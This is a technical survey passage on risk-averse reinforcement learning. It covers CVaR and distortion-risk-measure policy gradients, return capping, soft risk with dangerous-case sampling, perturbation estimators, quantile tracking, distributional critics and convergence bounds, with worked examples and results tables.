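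Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success". Suppose that the worst share $\beta$ of returns are identical and $\beta>\alpha$. They prove that the chance of escaping within $n$ updates of $m$ episodes is at most

$$n\,e^{-2m(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.25$ and 400 episodes per update, a million updates have less than a one in ten million chance.

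The effect appeared in a maze where a short path to the goal passes a guard post. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. In one episode in five, a guard is present and deducts a random number of points that averages 32, so a cautious agent should take the longer path around the post. During training with $\alpha=0.05$, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most of the worst episodes, the agent reached neither the goal nor the guard, and the return was exactly −32.

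Tamar and colleagues considered discrete rewards a minor issue because adding a little smooth noise to the total reward makes their theorem apply. They saw no problem in Tetris, where scores vary widely. On the plateau of the gambling example, adding uniform noise between 0 and 0.01 gives a derivative of about −0.003 at $p=0.9$. The sign is correct, but the signal is tiny unless the optimiser rescales small gradients, as Adam does.

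### Restoring a signal

One remedy, soft risk, starts training by maximising the mean and gradually lowers the level $\alpha'$ to its target. Another, return capping, maximises the mean of $\min(R,C)$ for some cap $C$. The table shows the derivative of each objective with respect to $p$ in the gambling example at $p=0.9$. A negative derivative is correct because following it reduces gambling.

| Objective | Derivative at $p=0.9$ |
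|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0 |
| Soft risk, $\alpha'=1$ | +0.5 |
| Soft risk, $\alpha'=0.5$ | −2 |
| Smoothed CVaR, $\lambda=0.1$ | −0.16 |
| Smoothed CVaR, $\lambda=1$ | −0.93 |
| Mean return capped at 2 | −1 |
| Mean return capped at 5 | +0.5 |

Soft risk provides a signal from the start, but the signal at first favours the risk-neutral choice. It turns negative only while $\alpha'$ lies between $p/2$ and $1-p/2$. This range is 0.45 to 0.55 at $p=0.9$ and shrinks to nothing as the policy approaches always gambling. The early phase of training pushes the policy in that direction.

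Greenberg and colleagues therefore combine soft risk with a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common during training. In the maze, these conditions are the presence of the guard and the size of the fee. The sampler uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a distribution to the conditions in the worst episodes and draws new conditions from it. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, so the sampler detects when other conditions become dangerous. Importance weights correct for the altered probabilities.

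They prove that if the sampler could draw exactly from the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its former value. This would cancel the increase in variance caused by using only the tail.

In the maze, soft risk alone learned the short path, and the sampler alone failed to learn the long one. CeSoR, which combines the two, learned the long path. In a driving task with $\alpha=0.01$, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, and plain GCVaR did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR. In a task of allocating servers to user requests, GCVaR kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand surged.

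It is less clear why the sampler preserves risk aversion. Exact importance weights would leave the average gradient unchanged, so the sampler would reduce noise without making the objective more cautious. Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5. The lower limit overcounts conditions that the sampler has made more than five times as common, which probably explains part of the effect. The method also requires control over the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but often not in a real system.

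Luo and colleagues' mixture method needs no such control. Their policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^n(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable one, and $w(s)$ decides how much to rely on each in state $s$. The CVaR gradient trains $w$ and $\pi'$. Every stored episode helps to train $\pi^n$, which raises returns early on and so breaks up the flat tail. The design assumes that caution matters only in some states. In their maze, the cautious and risk-neutral routes require different actions mainly near the start.

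With ten random seeds per method, the mixture learned cautious behaviour in a maze, in a lunar landing task and on three simulated robots. Plain GCVaR failed in the maze and on the two harder robots. But each update on those robots used 15 episodes at $\alpha=0.2$, so at most two episodes had nonzero weight. A larger batch would have been a fairer test of the plain method.

The mixture cannot help in the gambling example. There is only one decision, and the risk-neutral component always gambles.

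### Return capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but replaces any return above $C$ with $C$. The paper proves that if $C$ is the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR, any policy that maximises the mean capped return also maximises CVaR.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives a short proof. Since $\min(R,C)=C-(C-R)^+$, maximising the mean capped return is the same as maximising the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with $k$ fixed at $C$. This expression is at most the CVaR for every policy, and equals it for the best policy. A policy that does at least as well as the best policy on this expression must therefore have at least as high a CVaR.

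When $C$ equals the current VaR, the capped gradient differs from the usual CVaR gradient only by a factor and a baseline. Mead and colleagues present capping as a way to stop wasting episodes, but at this cap the episodes above VaR all have the same capped return, so they add little information. In the gambling example at $p=0.3$, using the mean capped return as the baseline lowers the variance of the gradient estimate by 28%, which is useful but far less than the fourfold gain that "using all the episodes" might suggest at $\alpha=0.25$.

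The larger benefit comes from keeping the cap above the current VaR when the policy is poor. At $p=0.9$ the current VaR is 0, and a cap of 0 would give no signal. With a cap of 2, the mean capped return is $2-p$, which has slope −1 at every $p$.

The right cap is unknown, so the algorithm moves $C$ towards each batch's sample VaR but never below a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the VaR of the best policy. Mead and colleagues often use a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

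Capping also lets an algorithm credit each action only with later rewards, which is not normally possible with CVaR. The reward at each step becomes the change in $\min(\text{total so far},C)$. These adjusted rewards add up to the capped return, apart from a constant, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can use them. The policy needs the accumulated reward as an input.

The comparison included plain GCVaR and CVaR-PPO, a version of PPO that trains only on the worst episodes. Mead and colleagues judged each method by the CVaR it reached relative to the number of environment steps.

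| Task | Plain GCVaR | CVaR-PPO | Return capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game, $\alpha=0.2$ | Learned to bet nothing | Below return capping | Best CVaR |
| Road navigation, $\alpha=0.05$ | Slow | 6 of 8 runs reached the goal | Similar to the successful CVaR-PPO runs |
| Continuous maze, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0 of 6 runs reached the goal | 2 of 6 runs found the cautious path | 6 of 6 runs found the cautious path |
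| Discrete maze, $\alpha=0.2$ | – | Found the cautious path | Found it in about half the steps |

In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the VaR of the best policy, the value the theorem requires, gave the worst results. The agent settled on the short, risky path before it found the long one. With a much lower minimum, the agent was at first indifferent between successful routes, so it had time to explore.

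In the lunar landing task, a minimum based on a policy of doing nothing was unreliable. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and learning that policy took 400,000 extra steps. They also tested the mixture method, which converged to the risk-neutral policy. Their version of the task gave a 70-point bonus for landing on the risky side, so the mixture's two components had opposing objectives. Luo and colleagues' version had no such bonus.

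For a new problem, I would first check how many episodes in a typical batch have nonzero weight. If few do but the worst returns differ, more episodes or a dangerous-case sampler should help. If the worst returns are identical, more episodes will not help, and the simplest remedy to try is return capping, with several values for the minimum.

### CVaR of a process that never ends

A power grid or a factory has no natural episodes, so Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, consider the cost of a single period once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, and minimise the mean of the highest costs. This criterion depends on how often bad periods occur and how bad they are. It does not distinguish ten isolated bad days from ten in a row, so it is unsuitable when losses accumulate towards bankruptcy.

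A change in the policy alters how often the system visits each state, and therefore the long-run VaR. The algorithm tracks three quantities along one continuous run:

- The threshold $v$ moves up after a cost above it and down after a cost below it.
- A table of Q-values, one for each state and action, estimates long-run consequences when each period costs $v+(C-v)^+/(1-\phi)$, where $C$ is now the period's cost and $\phi$ is a confidence level such as 0.9.
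- The policy moves a little towards the action with the lowest Q-value in each state.

This table-based method uses no scores. Wang and colleagues cite Bonetti and colleagues (2023), who apply policy gradients to per-period CVaR.

They prove that the threshold follows the current policy's VaR even while the policy changes. The corresponding result for the Q-values is more restrictive because it requires a single reference state in which the system spends more than half its time under every policy. Their own machine-replacement example violates this condition. The policy is guaranteed to converge only if, late enough in training, it comes close enough to a deterministic policy whose chosen actions are strictly best. That deterministic policy is then a local optimum.

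In the machine-replacement problem, all 30 runs ended with the best of the 32 deterministic policies, compared with 28 or 29 for an earlier method, RED, depending on the cost distribution. But the starting values already selected that policy, so the runs mainly tested whether the algorithm would stay there. With three other sets of starting values and adjusted settings, both methods found the best policy in every run. A small two-state example is better evidence of learning, because all 30 runs started from a policy with a CVaR of 2.21 and ended with the best one, at 0.73.

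## Alternatives to large sorted batches

A sorted-batch method estimates the whole return distribution afresh at every update. We can instead get a gradient by comparing the estimated risk of slightly different policies, which requires no scores. We can also carry quantile estimates over from one update to the next, so each update needs only one new episode, or train a second model, called a critic, to predict the return distribution.

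### Comparing slightly different policies

If we can estimate the objective for a fixed policy, we can estimate its slope by changing the parameters a little and comparing the two estimates. Changing one parameter at a time takes two evaluations per parameter. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, changes all of them at once. Prashanth and colleagues apply it to the CPT value $C(\theta)$:

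1. Draw a vector $\Delta$ whose $d$ entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Run $m$ episodes with parameters $\theta+c\Delta$ and $m$ with $\theta-c\Delta$, and estimate both CPT values from the sorted returns.
3. Change each parameter $\theta_i$ by a step size times
$$\frac{\hat C(\theta+c\Delta)-\hat C(\theta-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}.$$

For small $c$, the difference in the numerator is about $2c\sum_j\Delta_j\,\partial_j C$. Dividing by $2c\Delta_i$ leaves $\partial_i C$ plus the other partial derivatives, each multiplied by a random sign, so these extra terms average to zero.

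This update does not use the slope of the probability weights, so it works with the steep prospect-theory weights that a likelihood-ratio method has to trim. It also works for a deterministic policy, which has no score function. *An overview of SPSA* (2020) calls a finite-difference estimator the only viable option for CPT, but Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient theorem has since provided another.

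Vijayan and Prashanth use a close relative, the smoothed-functional method, for distortion risk measures and for the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They draw $n$ directions $v_i$ uniformly from the unit sphere and estimate the gradient by

$$\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\hat\rho(\theta+cv_i)-\hat\rho(\theta-cv_i)}{2c}\,v_i.$$

If the risk values are exact, the expected value of this estimate is the gradient of a smoothed objective, which replaces $\rho(\theta)$ with the mean of $\rho$ over a ball of radius $c$ around $\theta$. Each risk estimate takes $m$ episodes, so one update takes $2mn$ episodes.

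### Perturbation size against noise

A large perturbation $c$ measures the slope over too wide a range, while a small one divides the sampling noise by a small number. In Vijayan and Prashanth's bound on the squared error, the two competing terms are

$$c^2d^2L^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2C_1}{c^2mn},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $C_1/m$ bounds the mean squared error of one risk estimate. The best $c$ shrinks as $(mn)^{-1/4}$, and the squared error then falls only as $(mn)^{-1/2}$. Halving the typical error therefore takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times for a likelihood-ratio estimate. If the objective has three bounded derivatives, the error from curvature is of order $c^2$ instead of $c$, and eight times as many are enough.

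In the sure-2 problem with $g(s)=s^2$, suppose we perturb the gambling probability directly and split 100 episodes evenly between $p=0.5+c$ and $p=0.5-c$. The standard deviation of the estimated derivative falls from about 16 at $c=0.01$ to 1.6 at $c=0.1$ and 0.44 at $c=0.4$. The sorted estimators had standard deviations between 0.37 and 0.89. The largest perturbation does well here only because the objective is exactly quadratic in $p$, so central differences have no curvature error. In a simulator, using the same random numbers on both sides cuts the standard deviation at $c=0.1$ to about 0.8.

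Dividing by the perturbation size $c$ can also magnify bias in the risk estimates. With a weight function of Hölder exponent $\beta$, the error of an estimated CPT value is of order $m^{-\beta/2}$. If $c$ shrinks during training, a worst-case proof therefore needs $m$ to grow faster than $c^{-2/\beta}$, which is $c^{-4}$ for square-root weights. Lepel and Barakat point out that their estimator doesn't tie the growth of $m$ to $c$, because it never divides by a shrinking perturbation. In practice much of the bias may cancel, because the two policies are similar and their estimates err in the same direction.

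Averaging over more directions does not remove the part of the bias that fails to cancel. When $m=1$, the sorted estimate of a DRM is the single episode's return, so the update follows the gradient of the mean however large $n$ is. Vijayan and Prashanth's noise term has $mn$ in the denominator, so a large $n$ can make up for a small $m$ in reducing noise, but not in reducing bias. Their main on-policy result still holds because it increases $m$ too, and the bias of a smooth DRM estimate shrinks as $1/m$. Their off-policy theorem keeps $m$ fixed, so for a DRM the bias remains. The on-policy mean-variance estimate is unbiased and avoids the problem.

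The off-policy version saves simulation by using importance weighting to evaluate all the perturbed policies on the same stored episodes. But code that can compute the importance ratios can usually compute scores too, which leaves little reason to perturb the policy. The off-policy version's variance estimate also needs correcting, because it computes the variance of the weighted return $\omega R$, which is positive even when every episode returns exactly 1.

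### The cost of many parameters

SPSA needs only two evaluations per estimate, whatever the number of parameters $d$, but it can still take a lot of computation for large policies because the error grows with $d$. Even with exact risk values and negligible curvature, the mean squared error of a one-direction estimate is $d-1$ times the squared length of the gradient. With a million parameters, the typical error is about a thousand times as long as the gradient.

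Vijayan and Prashanth prove that with $T$ updates, step size $T^{-1/2}$, $c=T^{-1/4}$ and $m=n=\sqrt T$, the expected squared gradient norm at a randomly chosen update is of order $1/\sqrt T$. They call a point $\varepsilon$-stationary when the squared norm is at most $\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the norm itself, the number of updates is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Each update uses $2T$ episodes, so the total in that case is $2T^2$ episodes, or order $\varepsilon^{-8}$. The leading terms of the bound on the squared norm also contain $d^2$, so the bound on total episodes grows as $d^8$.

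These exponents partly reflect the parameter choices. The smoothed gradient is an average of true gradients within distance $c$, so it differs from the true gradient by at most $cL$, without the factor $d$. A constant step size, a perturbation proportional to $\varepsilon$ and suitably balanced batches reduce the total to order $d^2\varepsilon^{-6}$. For a large network, this is still far worse than a likelihood-ratio method. The CPT version of SPSA has no known rate to compare. Vijayan and Prashanth note that its guarantee is asymptotic and assumes that the CPT value is three times continuously differentiable in the parameters, which is hard to check.

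Lepel and Barakat compared their likelihood-ratio algorithm with the CPT version of SPSA on 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 9 by 9 grids, with ten runs each. Their algorithm scaled better to the larger grids. This fits the theory, but grid size is not the same as parameter count, and larger grids also tend to have longer episodes and rewards that are harder to find. Longer episodes add noise to the score, which should favour perturbation, so the result is somewhat stronger evidence than it looks. Perturbation remains a reasonable choice for a controller with a few dozen parameters or one whose action probabilities are unavailable.

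### Carrying quantiles from one update to the next

Threshold tracking for CVaR keeps a running estimate of one quantile. Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion Risk Measure-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a grid of $N$ quantiles and so to any DRM. Their algorithm, DRM-based policy optimization (DPO), approximates the objective by $\sum_i a_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the quantile at level $(2i-1)/(2N)$ and

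$$a_i=g\Big(1-\frac{i-1}N\Big)-g\Big(1-\frac iN\Big).$$

It stores an estimate of each quantile and a vector $D_i$ that estimates the quantile's gradient. After an episode with return $R$ and score $\psi$, it makes three changes:

$$D_i\leftarrow D_i+\gamma_D\big(-\mathbf 1\{R\le q_i\}\,\psi-\hat f_i D_i\big),$$
$$q_i\leftarrow q_i+\gamma_q\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2N}-\mathbf 1\{R\le q_i\}\Big),$$
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma_\theta\sum_{i=1}^N a_iD_i.$$

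The number $\hat f_i$ estimates the density of returns at $q_i$ using a kernel of width $h$ centred on $q_i$, which is large when $R$ is close to $q_i$. The expected update to the vector $D_i$ is zero when $D_i$ equals $-\nabla F(q_i)/f(q_i)$, the quantile gradient derived earlier. Because the recursion solves for this ratio gradually, it never divides by a noisy density estimate.

The three step sizes shrink at different rates, so that $\gamma_\theta/\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_q/\gamma_D$ both tend to zero. The quantiles and the policy therefore barely change while the quantile gradients are being estimated, and the policy moves slowly enough that the estimates of the quantiles and their gradients are almost up to date at each policy update.

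Quantile trackers lag behind the returns if the policy moves too fast. Suppose each update raises all returns by $u$. Ignoring noise, the tracker for level $z$ then settles at the lower level $z-u/\gamma_q$, provided this is positive. If $u/\gamma_q=0.01$, the median tracker settles at the 49th percentile, which hardly matters, but the tracker for the 5% quantile settles at the 4th percentile. With $N=100$, the lowest tracker has level 0.5%, so it never settles and falls further behind at every update. Cautious distortions give these low quantiles the most weight.

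The quantile gradients also take a lot of memory. With a million parameters and $N=100$, the vectors $D_i$ together contain 100 million numbers. The method requires the returns to have a density. In the sure-2 problem, the quantile gradients are zero at nearly all levels even though the DRM's gradient is not zero.

DPO updates after a single episode, but its convergence analysis averages over a batch of $B$ episodes and requires $Bh$ to grow without limit while $h$ shrinks to zero, so the batch must also grow. Under these conditions, the theorem gives convergence to the unique maximum of the grid objective if that objective is strictly concave in $\theta$, and to a stationary point otherwise. Strict concavity is unrealistic for a neural network, and even the softmax policy in the two-action example lacks it. The paper states the theorem for reinforcement learning and defers the proofs to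 a journal version.

### Storing only the quantiles

Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization*, remove the need for growing batches by tying the step size $\gamma_D$ to the kernel width. They also give a simpler algorithm for smooth distortions. It drops the vectors $D_i$ and uses the gaps between stored quantiles to represent the density. With $z_i$ for the level of $q_i$, the policy update is

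$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma_\theta\,\psi\sum_{i}g'(1-z_i)\,(q_i-q_{i-1})\,\mathbf 1\{R\le q_i\}.$$

This is the plug-in formula with stored quantiles in place of newly sorted returns. For $g(s)=s$, the update is approximately $\gamma_\theta(R-q_N)\psi$, which is REINFORCE with the top quantile as a baseline. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so it would lower returns when the objective is the mean.

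The simpler version stores $N$ numbers instead of $N$ vectors. With 1,000 grid points and 3,000 parameters, one of its updates took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 11.0 for the version with quantile gradients. The simpler version fails at a jump in $g$, where the slope does not exist, so a hybrid version keeps quantile gradients only for the grid intervals that contain a jump.

The paper proves that the squared distance between the parameters and the optimum after $k$ updates shrinks at a rate of $k^{-4/7}$ with quantile gradients and $k^{-2/3}$ without them, plus a grid error of order $N^{-2}$. Halving the distance therefore takes about 11 times as many updates with quantile gradients and eight times as many without, until the grid error dominates. A finer grid needs more memory and computing time but no extra episodes, whereas the number of episodes determines the resolution of a sorted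 batch. These rates require a strongly concave objective with a unique optimum inside the permitted region.

The theorems cover general stochastic optimisation problems in which $\theta$ may affect the probabilities of random inputs but not the rule that turns those inputs into an outcome. A policy affects an episode in the same way, so a reinforcement learning problem could in principle satisfy the theorems' conditions, but the paper does not verify them for one.

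In a portfolio problem with four samples per update, remembering quantiles between updates worked clearly better than recomputing them from each batch. It still worked better when the recomputing version used 20 or 40 samples and proportionally larger steps. This is the best evidence here that remembering quantiles can replace large batches, because the comparison covers 100 runs on a problem with a known solution.

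### Reusing episodes

The proximal variant, DPPO, uses each episode for several updates. It multiplies the indicator terms by the importance ratio $\omega$ between the current policy and the one that produced the episode, and it excludes episodes whose ratio is too far from 1. The 2024 version excludes them by setting $\omega$ to zero in the recursions. The quantile update then becomes $q_i\leftarrow q_i+\gamma_q z_i$, so every excluded episode raises all the quantile estimates. The 2025 version avoids this by skipping the update. Neither paper proves convergence for DPPO.

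The 2024 paper tests DPO and DPPO on a lottery whose tickets all have an expected return of zero and differ only in spread. REINFORCE and PPO, which maximise expected return, learned nothing, as expected, while DPO and DPPO improved all four risk objectives over ten runs. Here too the sign convention matters, because the objective labelled CVaR is the mean of the best 30% of returns, so the agent trained on it learned to seek risk.

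The 2025 paper compares DPPO with PPO over 20 training runs on a supply chain stock management task. The table shows average results for the best policy from each run.

| Method | Mean return | 0.1-quantile | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 825.4 | 797.5 | 849.1 |
| DPPO, mean | 849.3 | 827.0 | 891.8 |
| DPPO, risk-averse | 851.7 | 830.1 | 886.7 |
| DPPO, risk-seeking | 843.2 | 820.4 | 894.1 |

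The risk attitudes change the tails as expected, but only slightly. DPPO keeps most of its improvement over PPO even when it maximises the plain mean, so most of the improvement has little to do with risk. Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to PPO's critic, which they consider unstable late in training.

### Distortions made of polynomial pieces

A grid of quantiles is unnecessary if $g$ is piecewise polynomial. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* proves that a DRM equals the expected value of a fixed function of $m$ independent outcomes and finitely many quantiles exactly when $g$ is piecewise polynomial with pieces of degree at most $m$. As with the fixed-$k$ objectives, each power $s^r$ corresponds to the minimum of $r$ outcomes. A piece that applies only between two quantiles uses the same minimum, cut off at those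 quantiles.

The algorithm tracks the quantiles where pieces meet, and estimates the gradient by simultaneous perturbation. For CVaR, the estimate for parameter $i$ is

$$\frac{\min\{R^+,q\}-\min\{R^-,q\}}{2\alpha c\,\Delta_i},$$

where $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the returns of single runs with parameters $\theta+c\Delta$ and $\theta-c\Delta$. A running average of these estimates then moves the parameters. CVaR needs one stored quantile and no quantile gradient, since its $g$ has a kink but no jump. At $\alpha=0.05$, however, the estimate is zero in about 90% of updates, because both returns usually exceed $q$.

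Under smoothness conditions and suitable step sizes, every limit point of gradient ascent confined to the permitted region is stationary. If the method minimises a strongly convex objective, the typical distance to the optimum after $k$ updates falls at a rate close to $k^{-1/4}$, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many updates. The proofs cover general simulation, and there is no reinforcement learning experiment.

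The paper criticises grid methods because they require estimates of extreme quantiles, which are hard to obtain, and knowledge of the underlying model. The second criticism matters little in reinforcement learning, where the policy's score supplies the necessary derivative. Perturbation does not use that information. For a single polynomial, OrderGrad already combines a fixed number of outcomes with scores. Adding a few tracked quantiles to OrderGrad looks like a natural way to cover piecewise polynomials, though none of these papers analyses this combination.

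For other distortions, the paper substitutes a polynomial approximation, which leaves a fixed error. Its error bounds assume bounded derivatives. The paper also tests the Wang transform, $g(s)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\lambda)$, but the bounds do not cover it because its slope is infinite at one end.

### Learning the return distribution with a critic

The methods so far give every action in an episode the same credit, but a distributional critic can credit actions individually. This network takes a state, the reward accumulated so far and an action, and predicts the distribution of the remaining return. A common design outputs a set of quantiles, which are trained with the same up-and-down rule as the running quantiles, except that the network shares information between states.

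Write $z_t$ for the reward collected before step $t$ and $Z_t$ for the remaining return, without discounting. If the policy's inputs include $z_t$ and the time, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla\rho_g=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,z_t,t)\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi(z_t+Z_t)\mid s_t,z_t,a_t,t\big]\Big].$$

The inner expectation replaces the weight of the one outcome that occurred with the average weight over all outcomes that could have followed the action, which removes the noise from randomness after the action. The function $\varphi$ still depends on the return distribution of whole episodes, which running quantiles or the critic's prediction at the start of the episode can provide.

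Several algorithms mentioned by Jiang and colleagues apply the risk measure directly to the critic's learned distribution in each state and favour the action with the highest value. This optimises a different objective, because static CVaR is not time consistent. In the earlier coin-toss problem with 100 on the right branch, this method selects the sure 1 on the left, although the gamble is better for the episode as a whole. With $\varphi$, the average weights are −30 for the gamble and −38 for the sure option, up to a shared constant, so the method correctly favours the gamble.

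The critic adds error even when the objective is right. If the slope of $g$ is at most $G$, the error in an action's weight is at most $G$ times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions. This distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Critics usually train on the next reward plus their own prediction for the next state, so errors can add up over an episode. A finite set of quantiles also misses detail in the tail. For a standard normal return, the CVaR of the worst 5% is −2.06. A critic with ten exact quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on, would give −1.64, because its lowest output is the 5% quantile. With 100 exact quantiles, it would give −2.04.

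For continuous actions, we can also differentiate the critic's predicted value with respect to the action, then use the chain rule to get the gradient for the policy parameters. This doesn't require the score function, but it does require the critic's slope to be accurate, and a critic can predict values accurately and still get the slope wrong. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100a)$ in the predicted value is never larger than 0.01, but it changes the slope by as much as 1.

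A critic is worth trying when episodes are long or there is plenty of old data, since it can learn from individual steps. For short simulated episodes and a smooth distortion, stored quantiles are simpler and easier to check. In the table, $r$ is the highest polynomial degree, and memory means storage beyond the policy and the current batch.

| Method | Sources of bias | Episodes per update | Memory | Main assumptions |
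|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA for CPT | Curvature; bias of the CPT estimates | $2m$, with $m$ growing | None | CPT value three times differentiable in $\theta$ |
| Smoothed functional | Smoothing; bias of the risk estimates | $2mn$ | None | Gradient changes at a bounded rate |
| Quantiles and their gradients | Lag, kernel width, grid | 1 in practice; growing in the 2024 proof | $N$ numbers and $N$ vectors of length $d$ | Positive density at the quantiles; bounded scores |
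| Quantiles only | Lag, grid | 1 | $N$ numbers | As above, and smooth $g$ |
| Polynomial pieces with perturbation | Lag, curvature | About $2r+1$ | One vector, plus quantiles where pieces meet and their gradients at jumps | Piecewise-polynomial $g$; smooth return distribution |
| Distributional critic | Error in the predicted distribution or its slope | 1, or fewer with old data | A second network | Accurate critic that sees the accumulated reward |

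## Proving convergence and counting episodes

The number of updates a training run needs depends on how accurate each gradient estimate is and on how quickly the gradient changes as the policy changes. The rate of change matters because the gradient at the current parameters reliably predicts the effect of an update only when the update is small. For smooth distortions we can bound both the estimation error and this rate, and together the two bounds give an upper limit on the number of episodes needed to reach a point where the gradient is small.

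### How quickly the gradient changes

An objective is $L$-smooth if moving the parameters a distance $t$ changes its gradient by at most $Lt$. Vijayan and Prashanth prove that a DRM is smooth if its $g$ has slope at most $G$ and curvature at most $K$, and the policy is also smooth. If every action's score has length at most $b$, the matrix of second derivatives of its log-probability has norm at most $a$, and no episode lasts more than $H$ steps, then the corresponding bounds for a whole episode are $B=Hb$ and $A=Ha$.

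Differentiating the distribution function twice gives

$$\nabla^2F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{R\le x\}\,(\nabla^2\log p_\theta(\tau)+\psi\psi^\top)\big],$$

which has norm at most $A+B^2$. Moving the parameters a distance $t$ therefore changes $\nabla F(x)$ by at most $(A+B^2)t$ and $F(x)$ itself by at most $Bt$. The DRM gradient integrates the product $g'(1-F)\,\nabla F$ over thresholds from $-M$ to $M$. The first factor is at most $G$ and changes by at most $KBt$. The second is at most $B$ long. Multiplying each factor's change by the bound on the other factor, and integrating, gives

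$$L=2M\big[G(A+B^2)+KB^2\big].$$

Lepel and Barakat find the same constant for the CPT value, with the bound $U$ on the utilities in place of $M$. For the ordinary mean, $G=1$ and $K=0$.

The constant $L$ is valid but far from tight. In the sure-2 example with $g(s)=s^2$ and a softmax policy, $M=5$, $G=K=2$, $B=1$ and $A=1/4$, so $L=45$, but the second derivative of the objective with respect to $\theta$ never exceeds about 0.17.

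### From one update to the average gradient

Smoothness limits how much an objective can fall short of its linear approximation. For any step $\Delta$,

$$\rho(\theta+\Delta)\;\ge\;\rho(\theta)+\nabla\rho(\theta)\cdot\Delta-\frac L2\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Now let $\Delta=\eta\hat g$, where $\hat g$ is the gradient estimate and $\eta$ the step size. The product $\nabla\rho\cdot\hat g$ equals half of $\|\nabla\rho\|^2+\|\hat g\|^2-\|\hat g-\nabla\rho\|^2$, and so

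$$\rho(\theta_{k+1})\ge\rho(\theta_k)+\frac\eta2\|\nabla\rho(\theta_k)\|^2-\frac\eta2\|\hat g_k-\nabla\rho(\theta_k)\|^2+\frac\eta2(1-L\eta)\|\hat g_k\|^2.$$

If $\eta\le1/L$, the last term is nonnegative, so we can drop it. Each update then raises the objective by at least $\eta/2$ times the squared norm of the gradient, minus $\eta/2$ times the squared norm of the estimation error.

The objective cannot rise forever. Write $\rho^*$ for its highest possible value and $D=\rho^*-\rho(\theta_0)$ for the room above the starting policy. If the mean squared error of an estimate from $m$ episodes is at most $C/m$, adding up $N$ updates gives

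$$\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\rho(\theta_k)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2D}{N\eta}+\frac Cm.$$

The first term falls with more updates and the second with larger batches. The argument does not require an unbiased estimate, so it applies to estimates computed from sorted returns.

### Which policy to report

The inequality bounds the average squared length of the gradient over the whole run, so the gradient at the last policy can still be large. If the average over 100 updates is 0.01, the first 99 gradients could be zero and the last could have length 1.

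Vijayan and Prashanth therefore report a policy drawn at random from the run, whose expected squared gradient equals the average over the run. They draw from $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, but their sum covers $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{N-1}$. This mismatch adds at most $(2MGB)^2/N$ to the bound and does not change the rate. Lepel and Barakat state their result for the policy with the smallest gradient in the run, whose squared gradient is at most the average.

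Nobody observes the true gradients, so that best policy has to be chosen using estimates. Lepel and Barakat use batches large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within $\varepsilon/\sqrt5$ of the true gradient. Choosing the policy with the smallest estimated gradient therefore gives one whose true gradient has norm less than $2\varepsilon$, and requires no extra episodes.

### Choosing the step and batch sizes

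Vijayan and Prashanth use a looser inequality, bounding $\|\hat g\|^2$ by its largest possible value, $(2MGB)^2$, instead of cancelling it. This adds a term proportional to $\eta$ that larger batches do not reduce, so the step size has to shrink. With $\eta=1/\sqrt N$ and $m=\sqrt N$, every term in their bound on the squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

Reducing the gradient's length to $\varepsilon$ requires $1/\sqrt N$ to be of order $\varepsilon^2$. That takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes each, or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total. No other choice of $\eta$ and $m$ in their bound needs fewer episodes, because $\eta$ must be of order $\varepsilon^2$, which itself requires $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates.

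With a constant step size of $1/L$, the tighter inequality reduces the number of updates to about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Each update still uses a batch of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes, so the total drops to order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes. Lepel and Barakat prove this rate for CPT values with smooth weights, a class that includes smooth DRMs. They use a constant step size of at most $1/(4L)$, and their guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ instead of on average. All $N$ gradient estimates must therefore be accurate at once, which multiplies the batch size by about $\log N$.

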